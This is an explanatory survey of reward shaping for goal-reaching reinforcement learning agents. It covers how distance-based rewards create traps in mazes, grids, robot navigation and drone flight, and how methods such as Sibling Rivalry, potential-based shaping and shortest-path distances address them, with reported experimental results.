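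The worst case is a way out that leads directly away from the goal. Each metre then adds as much distance from the anti-goal as from the goal, so all the failed rollouts earn −2. This turns the trap into a plateau, which is still an improvement. No end point can earn less than the anti-goal, because the straight-line distance from an end point to the goal is never longer than the distance by way of the anti-goal.

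A designer rarely knows in advance where the agent will get stuck, and a fixed anti-goal can create new traps of its own. Sibling Rivalry, the method of Trott and colleagues, therefore estimates the anti-goal from the agent's current behaviour:

1. Run the same policy twice, with the same start and the same goal. The actions are partly random, so the two rollouts usually end in different places.
2. Recalculate the reward of each rollout, using the end point of the other as its anti-goal.
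3. Find out which rollout ended closer to the goal.
4. Always keep the farther rollout for training. Keep the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other.
5. Update the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm, and repeat.

Training on distance makes the closer rollouts more common, so their end points show where the policy would settle. If that place is a dead end, learning from those rollouts would draw the agent further into it, which is why the closer rollout is excluded even though it did better. The farther rollout gets a higher reward if it ends well away from the dead end, so the policy spreads out.

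The extra reward fades as the agent learns the task. When one rollout reaches the goal and the other fails, the anti-goal of the failed rollout is almost the same as the goal, so the two distances in the formula almost cancel and the failed rollout earns about 0. The agent is then back to the sparse reward, but with a policy that often succeeds.

### Results in the mazes

In the point maze, PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs, while plain PPO found it in none. Hindsight relabelling, which learns from failed rollouts by treating the places they reached as goals, succeeded in one of five. A curiosity bonus for surprising outcomes did no better, and a related bonus for novelty never led the agent to the goal. Each method had only five runs, but the difference between PPO with and without Sibling Rivalry leaves little doubt that the distance reward was trapping the agent.

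The ant maze has a simpler layout, a U-shaped corridor, but the body is harder to control. One policy moves the legs of a simulated ant, and another gives it a new subgoal every 20 steps, up to 25 times per episode. Even with the task split this way, plain PPO failed again, because the wall between the two arms of the U creates a local optimum for the policy that picks the subgoals. Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs, and curiosity found it in two. Hindsight relabelling found it in three but never reached a high success rate.

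Part of this contrast comes from the set-up. Trott and colleagues placed every goal at the far end of the U, whereas earlier researchers had spread goals over the whole maze. They acknowledge that goals along the way make the task much easier, since the agent can learn to reach near goals before distant ones. They chose the harder version because real tasks don't always provide such a range of goals.

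### A trap without walls

In the pixel-grid task, the agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and can switch the pixel it is on. It has 50 steps to reproduce a given picture. The distance is the number of pixels that differ from the picture, so each correct switch reduces it by one and no detour is necessary.

Plain PPO nevertheless made no progress. Suppose 20 of the picture's 169 pixels are on. An untrained agent that switches on a pixel at random is right about 12 per cent of the time, so each switch increases the distance by about 0.76 on average. The agent soon learns not to switch anything, and then it can't learn which pixels it should switch on.

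This may not strictly be a local optimum, because an agent that never switches could improve by switching slightly more often on the correct pixels, and it receives the picture as input. Trott and colleagues put the term in quotation marks and attribute the failure to the dynamics of learning. In practice the agent still got stuck, and Sibling Rivalry got it out. Agents trained with hindsight relabelling also learned this task quickly. Curiosity failed, because an agent can reach varied states without learning how its picture relates to the goal.

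The same thing happened at a larger scale in the video game Minecraft, where an agent had to build structures from blocks. When its reward depended on the number of wrong blocks, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build many of the structures exactly.

### Limits of the method

Sibling Rivalry needs a good value for ε. Trott and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 in the point maze, which is 10 units wide. When ε was low, the method threw away so many of the closer rollouts that the agent wandered and made slow progress. When ε was high, the agent went back to the top corridor. Values in between worked, and the main experiments used 5.

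The choice of ε matters more when the straight-line distance is more misleading. In a plain corridor, where distance is a good guide, every tested value worked. The method is most needed in the longest U-shaped maze, where almost every point along the route is farther from the goal than the dead end is, but success there depended on a carefully chosen ε.

It also requires complete rollouts between updates and an experimenter who can set the goal and run two attempts at it. But the two attempts don't need identical starting points. When Trott and colleagues drew the starting points separately from the same small area, the agent learned the point maze even faster.

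### Later attempts to avoid the trap

A standard policy makes a fresh random choice at every step, so a long detour needs many lucky choices in a row. DeWeese and Qu's method instead picks one complete set of choices at random and follows it for k steps before picking again. In the dead-end example with a single θ and k = 3, the agent either leaves all three times or stays put, so J = −2 + 3θ and the trap disappears. With k = 2 the trap shrinks, and the agent escapes from any θ above 0.2 instead of 1/3. DeWeese and Qu found that the bad local optimum in Bhandari and Russo's two-room example also disappeared at k = 3. They prove that the remaining local optima get exponentially closer to the best fixed policy as k grows, but each update also requires more computation. They have so far tested the method only on small examples.

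Most other attempts replace the straight-line distance. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot must follow an S-shaped path through a maze. With a reward based on straight-line distance, it walked towards the goal and pressed against the nearest wall. The designers then placed ten waypoints along the known solution and rewarded progress from one to the next. This is close to counting the remaining legs of the path, and it requires knowing the solution in advance.

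In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation by Reward Shaping*, Miranda, Neto and colleagues (2022) designed a reward to help robots navigate places they had never seen. A robot with short-range sensors can get caught in a pocket between obstacles because it can't see far enough to find the way around. Their reward uses map information that is available during training. They report that their robots avoided such pockets better than robots trained with the comparison methods, both in simulation and in the real world.

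An agent can also learn the distance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, Jiang and Qin (2020) train a network to estimate the number of steps from any state to any goal. The estimate is zero at the goal, and for any other state it is one step plus the estimate for the next state. They tested this on a map with a pocket near the goal, where the pocket is at most 10 steps from the start and the goal is more than 80 steps away. A standard algorithm with a distance reward went into the pocket and stayed there, and with a sparse reward it kept exploring without reaching the goal. The agent with learned distances also went into the pocket early in training, but later left it and reached the goal.

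Learned distances can go wrong in the same way as straight-line ones. *ChronoSRL* (2026) trains simulated ants to estimate the time to a goal, with extra terms in the training objective that shape these estimates. In its hardest maze, the estimates closely followed the number of steps the ant needed, with a rank correlation of 0.93. In another maze, where the goal was behind a wall, removing the extra terms made the estimates partly revert to following the straight-line distance.

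## The grid with lava: same optimal policy, different learning

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it can make them much easier or harder to find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem is about where learning ends, not how long it takes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect in 160 PPO training runs, changing only the reward within each comparison. They registered their main comparisons and statistical tests beforehand, so they could not pick whichever result looked good.

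### Two tasks and four rewards

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds for research. The room is a grid of 9 by 9 cells including the outer walls, which leaves 7 by 7 to move in. The agent starts in one corner and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. In one task a line of lava crosses the room, and in the other a wall does. Each has a single opening, and the map changes with every episode. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Farama Foundation's *Crossing*, the official description of the tasks, calls the wall version much easier.

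At each step the agent can turn or move one cell forward. It sees only a square of nearby cells, 7 by 7 in some runs and 5 by 5 in others, and has no memory. If it reaches the goal, it earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / 324), so a 20-step trip earns about 0.94.

Here is one possible map, where L is lava and X marks a cell used as an example below.

```
S . . L . . .
. . . L . . .
. . . L . . .
. . . . . . .
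. . . L . . .
. . . L . . .
. . X L . . G
```

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared four main rewards:

- **Sparse:** the task reward alone.
- **Straight-line potential:** the task reward plus shaping with Φ = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its value at the start, about 8.5.
- **Shortest-path potential:** the same with Φ = −b/B, where b is the number of moves to the goal around lava and walls, and B is its value at the start, 12.
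- **Progress bonus:** the task reward plus any rise in the straight-line potential, with no penalty when it falls. This repeats the mistake that made the bicycle ride in circles.

Both potentials start at −1 and are zero once the agent enters the goal or the lava. The training program computes them from the full map, which the agent never sees.

The potentials differ at cell X, which is 4 cells from the goal in a straight line but 10 moves away by the shortest path. The straight-line potential is −0.47 at X and −0.50 in the opening, so X, a dead end, has a higher potential than the only way through. The shortest-path potential is −0.83 at X and −0.50 in the opening.

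### What a single step pays

The shaping theorem concerns the discounted total over an episode. The shaping rewards for single steps can still differ greatly, as this table of rewards at X shows (γ = 0.99).

| Action at X | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the spot | +0.005 | +0.008 |
| Move up, towards the opening | −0.010 | +0.091 |
| Move right, into the lava | +0.47 | +0.83 |

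Turning on the spot pays for the same reason as standing still did in the earlier example with a potential of −10. The shaping reward has two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The part in square brackets measures progress and is zero if the agent stays where it is. The other part is positive whenever Φ is negative, and it grows with distance from the goal. At the start, where Φ is −1, it adds 0.01 per step.

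An agent that turns on the spot there for all 324 steps collects 3.24 without discounting. A 20-step trip to the goal collects about 2.0, with 0.94 for the task, 1 for progress and 0.1 from the per-step term. With discounting, the trip is worth more, at about 1.8 compared with 0.96 for turning on the spot. PPO does discount, but it learns from short stretches of experience and rescales the rewards according to how much they have varied. The theorem doesn't cover how these features of PPO affect learning.

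Stepping into lava gives a large reward because Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which gives the agent back its whole negative potential at once. If the agent stays alive and reaches the goal, it gets back the same discounted amount in small pieces, plus the task reward, so dying is never optimal.

An untrained agent cannot know this. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state, and makes an action more likely if the outcome beats that estimate. If the critic initially estimates 0 everywhere, then under the shortest-path potential, moving from X into the lava beats the estimate by 0.83, while moving up beats it by only 0.09. Once the critic estimates 0.83 at X and 0.75 in the cell above, neither move beats the estimate, and only the task reward makes a difference. This is analogous to the equivalence that Wiewiora proved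 for Q-learning. But here the critic must learn these values from the agent's small view of the map, even though they depend on the agent's position on the whole map.

The progress bonus has a more basic fault. Suppose the agent moves back and forth between two cells in line with the goal. Each round takes six actions (forward, two turns, forward, two turns) and earns 1/8.5, or about 0.118, for the half that approaches the goal. Repeated forever, this is worth

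0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

The time limit reduces this only slightly if the agent starts early in the episode. An agent next to the goal gets at most about 1.1 for entering it, so it does better to keep going back and forth. With the straight-line potential, the same round earns at most about 0.06, and the theorem ensures that it gives no advantage over going to the goal.

### Results on the lava grid

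The main measure was the area under the curve of success rate against training time. It equals the average success rate over training, so it is high if an agent learns quickly and does well afterwards. Each figure below is the mean of ten runs of three million steps each.

| Reward | Lava, 7 by 7 view | Lava, 5 by 5 view | Wall, 7 by 7 view | Wall, 5 by 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
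| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Progress bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

On the lava grid, the shortest-path potential performed better than the straight-line one, with p-values of 0.014 for the larger view and 0.010 for the smaller. Its results were also more consistent. With the larger view, all ten runs with this potential learned the task, while three runs with the straight-line potential and one with the sparse reward never did.

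The evidence that the shortest-path potential beats the sparse reward is much weaker with the larger view (p = 0.0499) than with the smaller view (p = 0.007). Both p-values are corrected for the number of comparisons. The larger view's p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a slightly different result in a single run could have pushed it over.

The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over the sparse reward on the lava grid. On the wall grid with the smaller view, it slowed learning (p = 0.002), even though the optimal policies were the same.

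None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned either task. Their final policies looped in almost every test episode. On the lava grid, these agents died in only 8 per cent of episodes during the first 500,000 steps, the lowest rate for any reward, but only because they spent their time collecting the bonus.

The other early death rates on the lava grid, with the larger view, were 22.5 per cent for the sparse reward, 28.9 per cent for the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent for the straight-line potential. Both potentials reward the agent for stepping into lava, so this alone can't explain the gap between them. The straight-line potential probably causes more deaths because it also leads the agent up to the lava, while the shortest-path potential leads it towards the opening.

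Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried to keep the agent away from lava by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to it. This didn't help. The agent died in 56.3 per cent of early episodes and learned no faster. The potential in the lava itself has to stay at zero, so lowering the potential beside it raises the reward for the fatal step, from 0.47 to 0.59 at X. The opening is also next to lava, so the change discourages the agent from using the opening.

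The study used only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, without tuning them for each reward. The shortest-path potential gives the agent information about the map through its reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test whether giving the same information directly to the critic would work as well.

### Why a good potential reduces exploration

The sparse agent failed mostly because it couldn't find the opening. Early in training it often died, but after about 100,000 steps it had learned to avoid the lava, and most of its failures were timeouts. In 88 per cent of those timeouts, it never crossed the line of lava.

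The shortest-path potential provides the missing information. With the larger view, 6 per cent of final test episodes timed out before the agent crossed the line, against 23 per cent with the straight-line potential. On the wall grid with the larger view, the sparse agent already learned quickly, so neither potential helped much.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, give a way to measure this benefit with the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play is enough to tell good actions from bad ones. In a task with three possible actions at each of twelve steps, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the agent may have to try nearly all 3¹², or 531,441, sequences. If every correct action earns a reward immediately, the agent can try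 the three actions at each step and keep the best, which takes 36 trials. The effective horizon falls from about twelve steps to about one.

Across 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks, all deterministic, the effective horizon predicted part of the change in training time. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that the saving comes from places the agent need not visit. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is at one end. Without guidance, a careful explorer has to search both halves, because any unvisited place might hold a large reward. If the designer supplies a rough estimate of each state's value, and the true value is never more than β times that estimate, then there is an upper limit on what an unvisited place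 can offer. When that limit is lower than what the agent can already get elsewhere, the agent can skip the place and everything reachable only through it, which in this example is half the maze.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the amount of experience needed to learn then depends mainly on the states the estimate can't rule out, not on the size of the whole maze. Their algorithm explores systematically and uses the estimate to limit its optimism about unexplored states. PPO does neither, so the proof doesn't cover PPO on the lava grid, although a good potential may reduce the experience needed there for a similar reason.

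### The runs that looped forever

The shortest-path potential failed badly in one setting, the wall grid with the 5 by 5 view. Three of its ten runs there never learned the task, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out. The other seven reached final success rates of 94 per cent or more. All ten sparse runs learned the task, as did all ten shortest-path runs with the larger view.

The per-step term seemed to cause the failures. In the failed runs, the total undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for episodes that timed out and 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential everywhere except where an episode ends, so that it ran from 0 at the start to almost 1 beside the goal. Standing still then gave a small negative reward instead of a positive one.

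Two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. In the runs that did learn, episodes that timed out now had a clearly lower shaping total than episodes that reached the goal, so the change had its intended effect on the rewards. The per-step term therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The shift also had a drawback. When the agent enters the goal from a neighbouring cell, it loses that cell's potential of 0.92. This nearly cancels the task reward of about 0.94, so the reward for the final step hardly stands out. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5 per cent of training episodes.

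The cause of the loops is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may not be able to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or that rescaling the rewards may interfere. They planned this experiment after seeing the first failures, and ten runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the loops occur.

### Constant shifts and starting values

Adding a constant to a potential changes learning in Q-learning too, and there the reason is clearer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, by Müller and Kudenko, looks at the first time an agent tries an action. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for that action only if

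r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. Ideally, this should hold for moves towards the goal and fail for moves away from it.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, all estimates start at 0 and γ = 0.95. A move towards the goal with a shaping reward of 0.05 gives −0.95 in total, so its estimate falls and the agent tries something else next time. Shifting the potential by −20 adds 1 to every ordinary step, because 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1. The same move now gives +0.05, and the agent repeats it.

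Müller and Kudenko tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 in a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each starting estimate, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Even with the ideal potential, V*, how quickly an agent learns depends on its starting estimates. In a 25 by 25 grid, an agent with that potential learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

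The shift of −20 has a side effect that also appears, on a smaller scale, in the lava grid. The agent gets about 20 back whenever an episode ends, even if it has run out of time. In the grid with a penalty of 1 per step, some runs learned very quickly with the matching shift, but others got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

The shift also helped with a neural network in Mountain Car, a standard test where a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Each step gave a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. The network solved the task reliably only when the shift added 0 or 1 to each step's reward, and adding 1 gave the best results.

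### Potentials that the agent learns

A designer who has no good guess about which states are valuable can use the agent's estimates instead. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential to the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η. In tests with DQN on 40 Atari video games, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and got worse in six. These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they use the best of six values of η for each game. The median score over all the games rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level.

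This potential gives the agent no new information about the task, so the gain must come from something else. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple learning rule, the method has the same effect as dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same factor. Part of the gain may therefore come from larger updates. Their proof that learning converges covers positive values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 for γ = 0.99, but a value of about 2 worked best in the games.

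A designer can also learn the potential from a model that can interpret images. Müller and Kudenko (2026) did this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They gave the model pairs of pictures of a robot arm, asked which picture was closer to the goal, and trained a potential on its answers. To test how much wrong answers matter, they replaced the model with a program that answered correctly at a chosen rate. In a door-opening task, the answers sped up learning even when only 60 per cent were correct. When every answer was wrong, the agent started out worse than with the sparse reward but still learned the task.

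Errors did more damage when a comparison method added the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential. In three of five tasks, this interfered with learning a good policy.

### Easier tuning on a running robot

A potential can be useful even if it hardly speeds up learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run at a commanded speed. They added rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs, either directly or as potentials. The potentials sped up learning only marginally, but they made the ten training runs more alike.

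Potentials also made the weights of the extra rewards much easier to choose. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value, and performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. A direct reward is added at every step that the agent holds a posture, so with a large weight it can exceed the reward for running well. A potential rewards only changes in posture, and these rewards largely cancel over time.

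These results required leaving γ out of the shaping reward, using Φ(s') − Φ(s) instead, because the standard formula made learning unstable. This change gives up the exact guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The standard formula adds a term of (γ − 1)Φ at every step, which may have caused the instability. The robot acts 100 times a second, so its posture changes very little between steps, and this term can easily outweigh the change in Φ from the robot's progress.

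## Houses and cluttered airspace: rewards from shortest-path distance

The agent in the point maze went into a corridor near the goal and stayed there. Robot designers had seen the same problem decades earlier in robots that didn't learn.

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, steered a robot arm with an artificial potential field. The goal attracts the robot, every nearby obstacle repels it, and the robot follows the total force. The method needs only the distances to nearby obstacles, not a planned path, so the arm could avoid moving objects in real time. Roboticists give the goal the lowest potential so that the robot moves downhill, whereas shaping potentials have the opposite sign and are highest at the goal.

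The forces can also cancel. Suppose the goal lies straight behind a long wall and pulls with a constant force of 1, while the wall pushes back with a force of 1/d² at a distance of d metres. The robot stops 1 metre from the wall, and if it drifts sideways, the goal pulls it back. Khatib acknowledged that such local minima can trap a robot before it reaches its goal, and proposed that a higher-level planner supply intermediate goals.

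Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, tested potential fields on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot that travelled at up to 0.8 metres per second. They list dead ends as the best-known problem, but the forces from two door posts can also add up to a push away from the doorway. A break in a wall could set the robot swinging from side to side, and in a narrow corridor the swings ended in a collision. Their equations show that fast, heavy robots are the most likely to swing. They concluded that simulations and slow robots had hidden these problems, and they abandoned potential fields.

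### A field with a single minimum

Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, looked for a field with no minimum except at the goal. Their robot is a point in a round room with round obstacles that don't touch, and the designer knows the exact position and size of each one. For a position q and a goal g, the field is

φ(q) = |q − g|² / ( |q − g|^(2k) + β(q) )^(1/k)

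Here β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each factor is zero at its own boundary and positive in free space, so φ is 0 at the goal and 1 at every boundary. The designer chooses the whole number k, and if it is too small, the field may still have local minima. Raising k gives the goal's pull more weight and moves the remaining flat points close to the obstacles, where there is always a downhill direction along the obstacle's surface. Rimon and Koditschek proved that a large enough k exists for every such room.

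They call this a navigation function. From a few starting positions, such as a point exactly behind an obstacle, the robot still stops at a flat point before reaching the goal. No smooth field can avoid this, but any small nudge frees the robot. *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) extends the construction to rooms that a designer can smoothly deform into round ones. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, notes that the method is hard to apply to complicated, high-dimensional problems, where the designer has no explicit description of the obstacles or of how the free space connects.

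### Counting moves on a map

On a grid, a computer can compute a field without dead ends by counting moves to the goal. In the left map, A is the inner end of a pocket, G is the goal and # is a wall. The right map gives the number of moves from each cell to G.

```
.  .  .  .  .        6  5  4  3  2
.  #  #  #  .        7  #  #  #  1
.  .  A  #  G        8  9 10  #  0
.  #  #  #  .        7  #  #  #  1
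.  .  .  .  .        6  5  4  3  2
```

Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method, works outwards from the goal:

1. Give G the number 0 and every other cell infinity.
2. Pick the cell with the lowest number among those not yet picked.
3. For each free neighbour, add the cost of the step between them to the picked cell's number. If the result is lower than the neighbour's number, replace it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every cell has had its turn.

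Each cell with a route to G gets its final number from a neighbour closer to G, so it always has a neighbour with a lower number. An agent that always moves to a lower number therefore reaches G. From A the numbers fall steadily from 10 to 0, while the straight-line distance to G first rises from 2 to about 4.5 at the corner of the map. LaValle's *Navigation functions* compares this to leaving an airport terminal by walking towards the lower gate numbers.

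The guarantee depends on an accurate map. Suppose a crate that isn't on the map blocks the middle cell of the top row. The cell to its left has a distance of 5, and its only free neighbour has 6, so that cell is now a local minimum. LaValle explains in *Grid-Based Navigation Functions for Motion Planning* that the grid must also have small cells, because a real robot can end up anywhere and needs a good direction from there.

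### A drone in clutter

A learning agent doesn't have to follow the field directly. The designer can instead reward each drop in distance during training and then let the agent act without a map. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone this way. It receives a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, its own motion and the position of the goal relative to itself, and it sets its thrust and orientation 100 times a second. The navigation reward is

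λ × clip( V(t−1) − V(t), −C, C )

V is the shortest-path distance at the drone's position, interpolated between grid cells. λ is a weight. The clip function keeps the result between −C and C so that no single step has too much influence. Other terms reward success and penalise crashes, jerky control, unsafe speeds or heights, and flying too fast towards an obstacle.

Clipping could bring back the problem of the circling bicycle if C were too small. At 9 metres per second, the drone covers 0.09 metres per step. With C = 0.05 and λ = 1, retreating 0.9 metres at that speed would take ten steps and reduce the total reward by 0.5, while returning at 5 metres per second would take 18 steps and add 0.9. The drone could then accumulate reward by flying back and forth. Setting C above the longest possible step prevents this.

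Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 simulated drones at once among trees and cylinders. They then tested the policies in eight new scenes, each 64 metres long, with leaning cylinders, frames and thin poles. Each entry in the table is the share of 400 flights that succeeded.

| Navigation reward | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75% | 35% | 21.25% | 0% |
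| Shortest-path distance | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |

The gap is about 10 percentage points at the lowest speed and almost 44 at the highest. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the straight-line reward, which is short-sighted and leads the drone into U-shaped traps. Higher speed probably makes this worse because the drone has less time to correct a bad approach.

Each entry is based on 400 flights, so chance in the test flights can't explain the larger gaps. The table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs, which the lava-grid comparison measured with ten runs per reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that most evidence for shortest-path distance, including this study, comes from rewards that don't follow the exact potential-based formula.

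### Rewarding only new progress

Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, deal with maps that turn out to be partly wrong. Instead of a grid they use a graph. A program scatters random points through the free space, links neighbouring points if nothing lies between them, and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the links. The agent then receives

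- a penalty for hitting an obstacle,
- a large reward for reaching the goal,
- a small bonus whenever it gets closer to the goal, measured along the graph, than at any earlier time in the episode,
- and 0 otherwise.

Because the bonus depends on the agent's closest distance so far, Luo and Cai add that distance to the state. Without it, the same move from the same place could earn different rewards, and the task would not be a Markov decision process.

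The map with the crate shows how Luo and Cai's reward differs from an ordinary progress reward. Suppose the agent has reached the cell numbered 5 beside the crate and must go back and take the lower route. An ordinary progress reward gives it a total of −3 over the first three moves and +3 over the next three. Luo and Cai's reward replaces this trap with a short plateau: the agent gets 0 for six moves and a bonus on the seventh, when it first reaches a cell numbered 4.

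The agent earns nothing by going back and forth, since only a new closest distance counts. But a route past many graph points can earn more bonuses than a direct one. Luo and Cai limit this effect by making the goal reward much larger than the bonus.

Luo and Cai tested the graph-based reward with PPO in flat mazes and in a block of 4 by 4 by 4 rooms with a single passage from each floor to the next. They compared it with a plain distance reward, two curiosity bonuses and a reward based on a tree of paths, which gives only one route to the goal. With all the doors open, agents trained with the graph or the tree always reached the goal, and the others never did. When three doors on one floor were blocked, success stayed near 100 per cent with the graph but fell to 0 with the tree. Once a blocked door cuts the tree's only route, the agent can't collect the rewards beyond that door and is left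 with a sparse reward.

These all-or-nothing scores come from mazes that Luo and Cai designed to make plain distance fail, so they are weak evidence of the benefit in an ordinary building. The experiments were also only in simulation.

### The standard reward indoors

Researchers usually train indoor robots in simulators such as Habitat, which can load 3D scans of real buildings. In the simplest task, point-goal navigation, the agent receives the coordinates of the goal relative to its starting point. The usual reward for each step is

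d(t−1) − d(t) − 0.01

plus a bonus for success, where d is the shortest-path distance in metres. The first term pays for progress. The 0.01 is a step cost that favours quick trips, and the bonus makes it worthwhile to finish at the goal rather than just near it. In a common set-up the agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn by 30 degrees or stop. A forward move along the shortest path then earns 0.24, and a turn costs 0.01. A trip with 36 such moves and 10 turns earns 9 − 0.46 = 8.54 before the bonus.

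In 2019, Wijmans and colleagues used this approach to train agents with DD-PPO, an algorithm that spreads PPO's simulations over many processors. After 2.5 billion camera frames, the agents were nearly perfect at point-goal navigation in buildings they had never seen. Researchers still use DD-PPO, but much of their attention has moved to goals that aren't given as coordinates.

### Rewards for lucky guesses

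In object-goal navigation, the agent has to find an object, such as a mug, without being given its location. The simulator has that location, so it can still calculate the progress reward. The agent then receives rewards for moves that it had no way of identifying as right.

Suppose the agent stands at a junction with one room 4 metres to the left and another 4 metres to the right, and it can't see which room has the mug. If it goes left and the mug is there, it earns 4. If the mug is on the right, it loses 4 by going left, then earns 8 on the way to the other room. The total is 4 in both cases, so the reward doesn't penalize searching overall. But the same 16 moves from the same view earn +4 in half of the episodes and −4 in the other half. The agent needs a lot of experience to average out this noise, and a sensible look into a room without the mug is at first penalized like a mistake.

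The agent can still learn from the average reward. If the room on the left looks like a kitchen and 70 per cent of mugs are in kitchens, going left earns an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 over those 16 moves, so over many houses the agent can learn to look in kitchens first. An agent given the goal's coordinates starts with much more information, because it knows which way the goal lies and can often see whether a door leads in that direction, although it can't see around corners either.

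Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, have a more practical objection, that the shortest-path distance to an object may not be available outside certain simulators. They replace it with rewards for what the agent can see. The agent earns a partial reward for spotting the target or a large object often found near it, such as a worktop for a mug. In one version, the reward grows with the area of the object's outline box in the image:

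0.1 × (target reward) × (how closely the two objects go together) × (1 − √(A₁/A₂))

A₁ is the area of the box when the agent first saw the object, and A₂ is its area now. Halving the distance makes the box four times as large, so the last factor becomes 0.5. A second version estimates the distance from a depth image.

The strongest of the four agents succeeded on 69 per cent of longer trips with the depth version, up from 52 per cent with a reward only for finding the target. But its trips became less direct, perhaps because it had a reason to explore around the related objects first. The two weakest agents succeeded slightly less often over all trips with the depth version than with the simple reward.

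### Wandering towards a photograph

In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal and must find that place. *Think before Go* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward that Al-Halah and colleagues used in the ZER system in 2022. This reward has the same progress term and step penalty as the point-goal reward. Within 1 metre of the goal, the agent is also rewarded for turning towards the view in the photograph. It gets 5 for reaching this area and another 5 if it faces within 25 degrees of the right direction while there.

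Li and colleagues found that agents trained with this reward tend to move back and forth over short distances. This earns no net reward for progress, because any progress cancels out, but the penalty is very small. Moving forward, turning around, moving back and turning around again takes 14 actions and reduces the total reward by 0.14. Even 100 wasted steps reduce it by only 1, while success earns up to 10. An agent that doesn't recognise anything in the photograph therefore has little incentive to search efficiently.

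Li and colleagues first train the agent with the original reward until it makes steady progress, then add two penalties, one for every metre travelled and one for returning to a spot it has already visited. An untrained agent wanders at random, so its progress averages about zero. If the penalties applied from the start, they would keep adding up, and the agent could settle into a local optimum where it stands still, like the Minecraft agent that stopped placing blocks. After the penalties are added, about 10 million more steps are enough to reduce the wandering noticeably.

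The table shows the effect in scanned buildings from the Gibson collection. Path efficiency is the SPL score, which counts a failed trip as 0 and a successful one as the shortest path length divided by the agent's path length.

| Reward | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| With revisit penalty | 91.6% | 70.6% |
| With distance penalty | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| With both penalties | 94.0% | 71.2% |

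Each penalty alone made trips more efficient but lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. Together they raised efficiency by 5 points and the success rate slightly.

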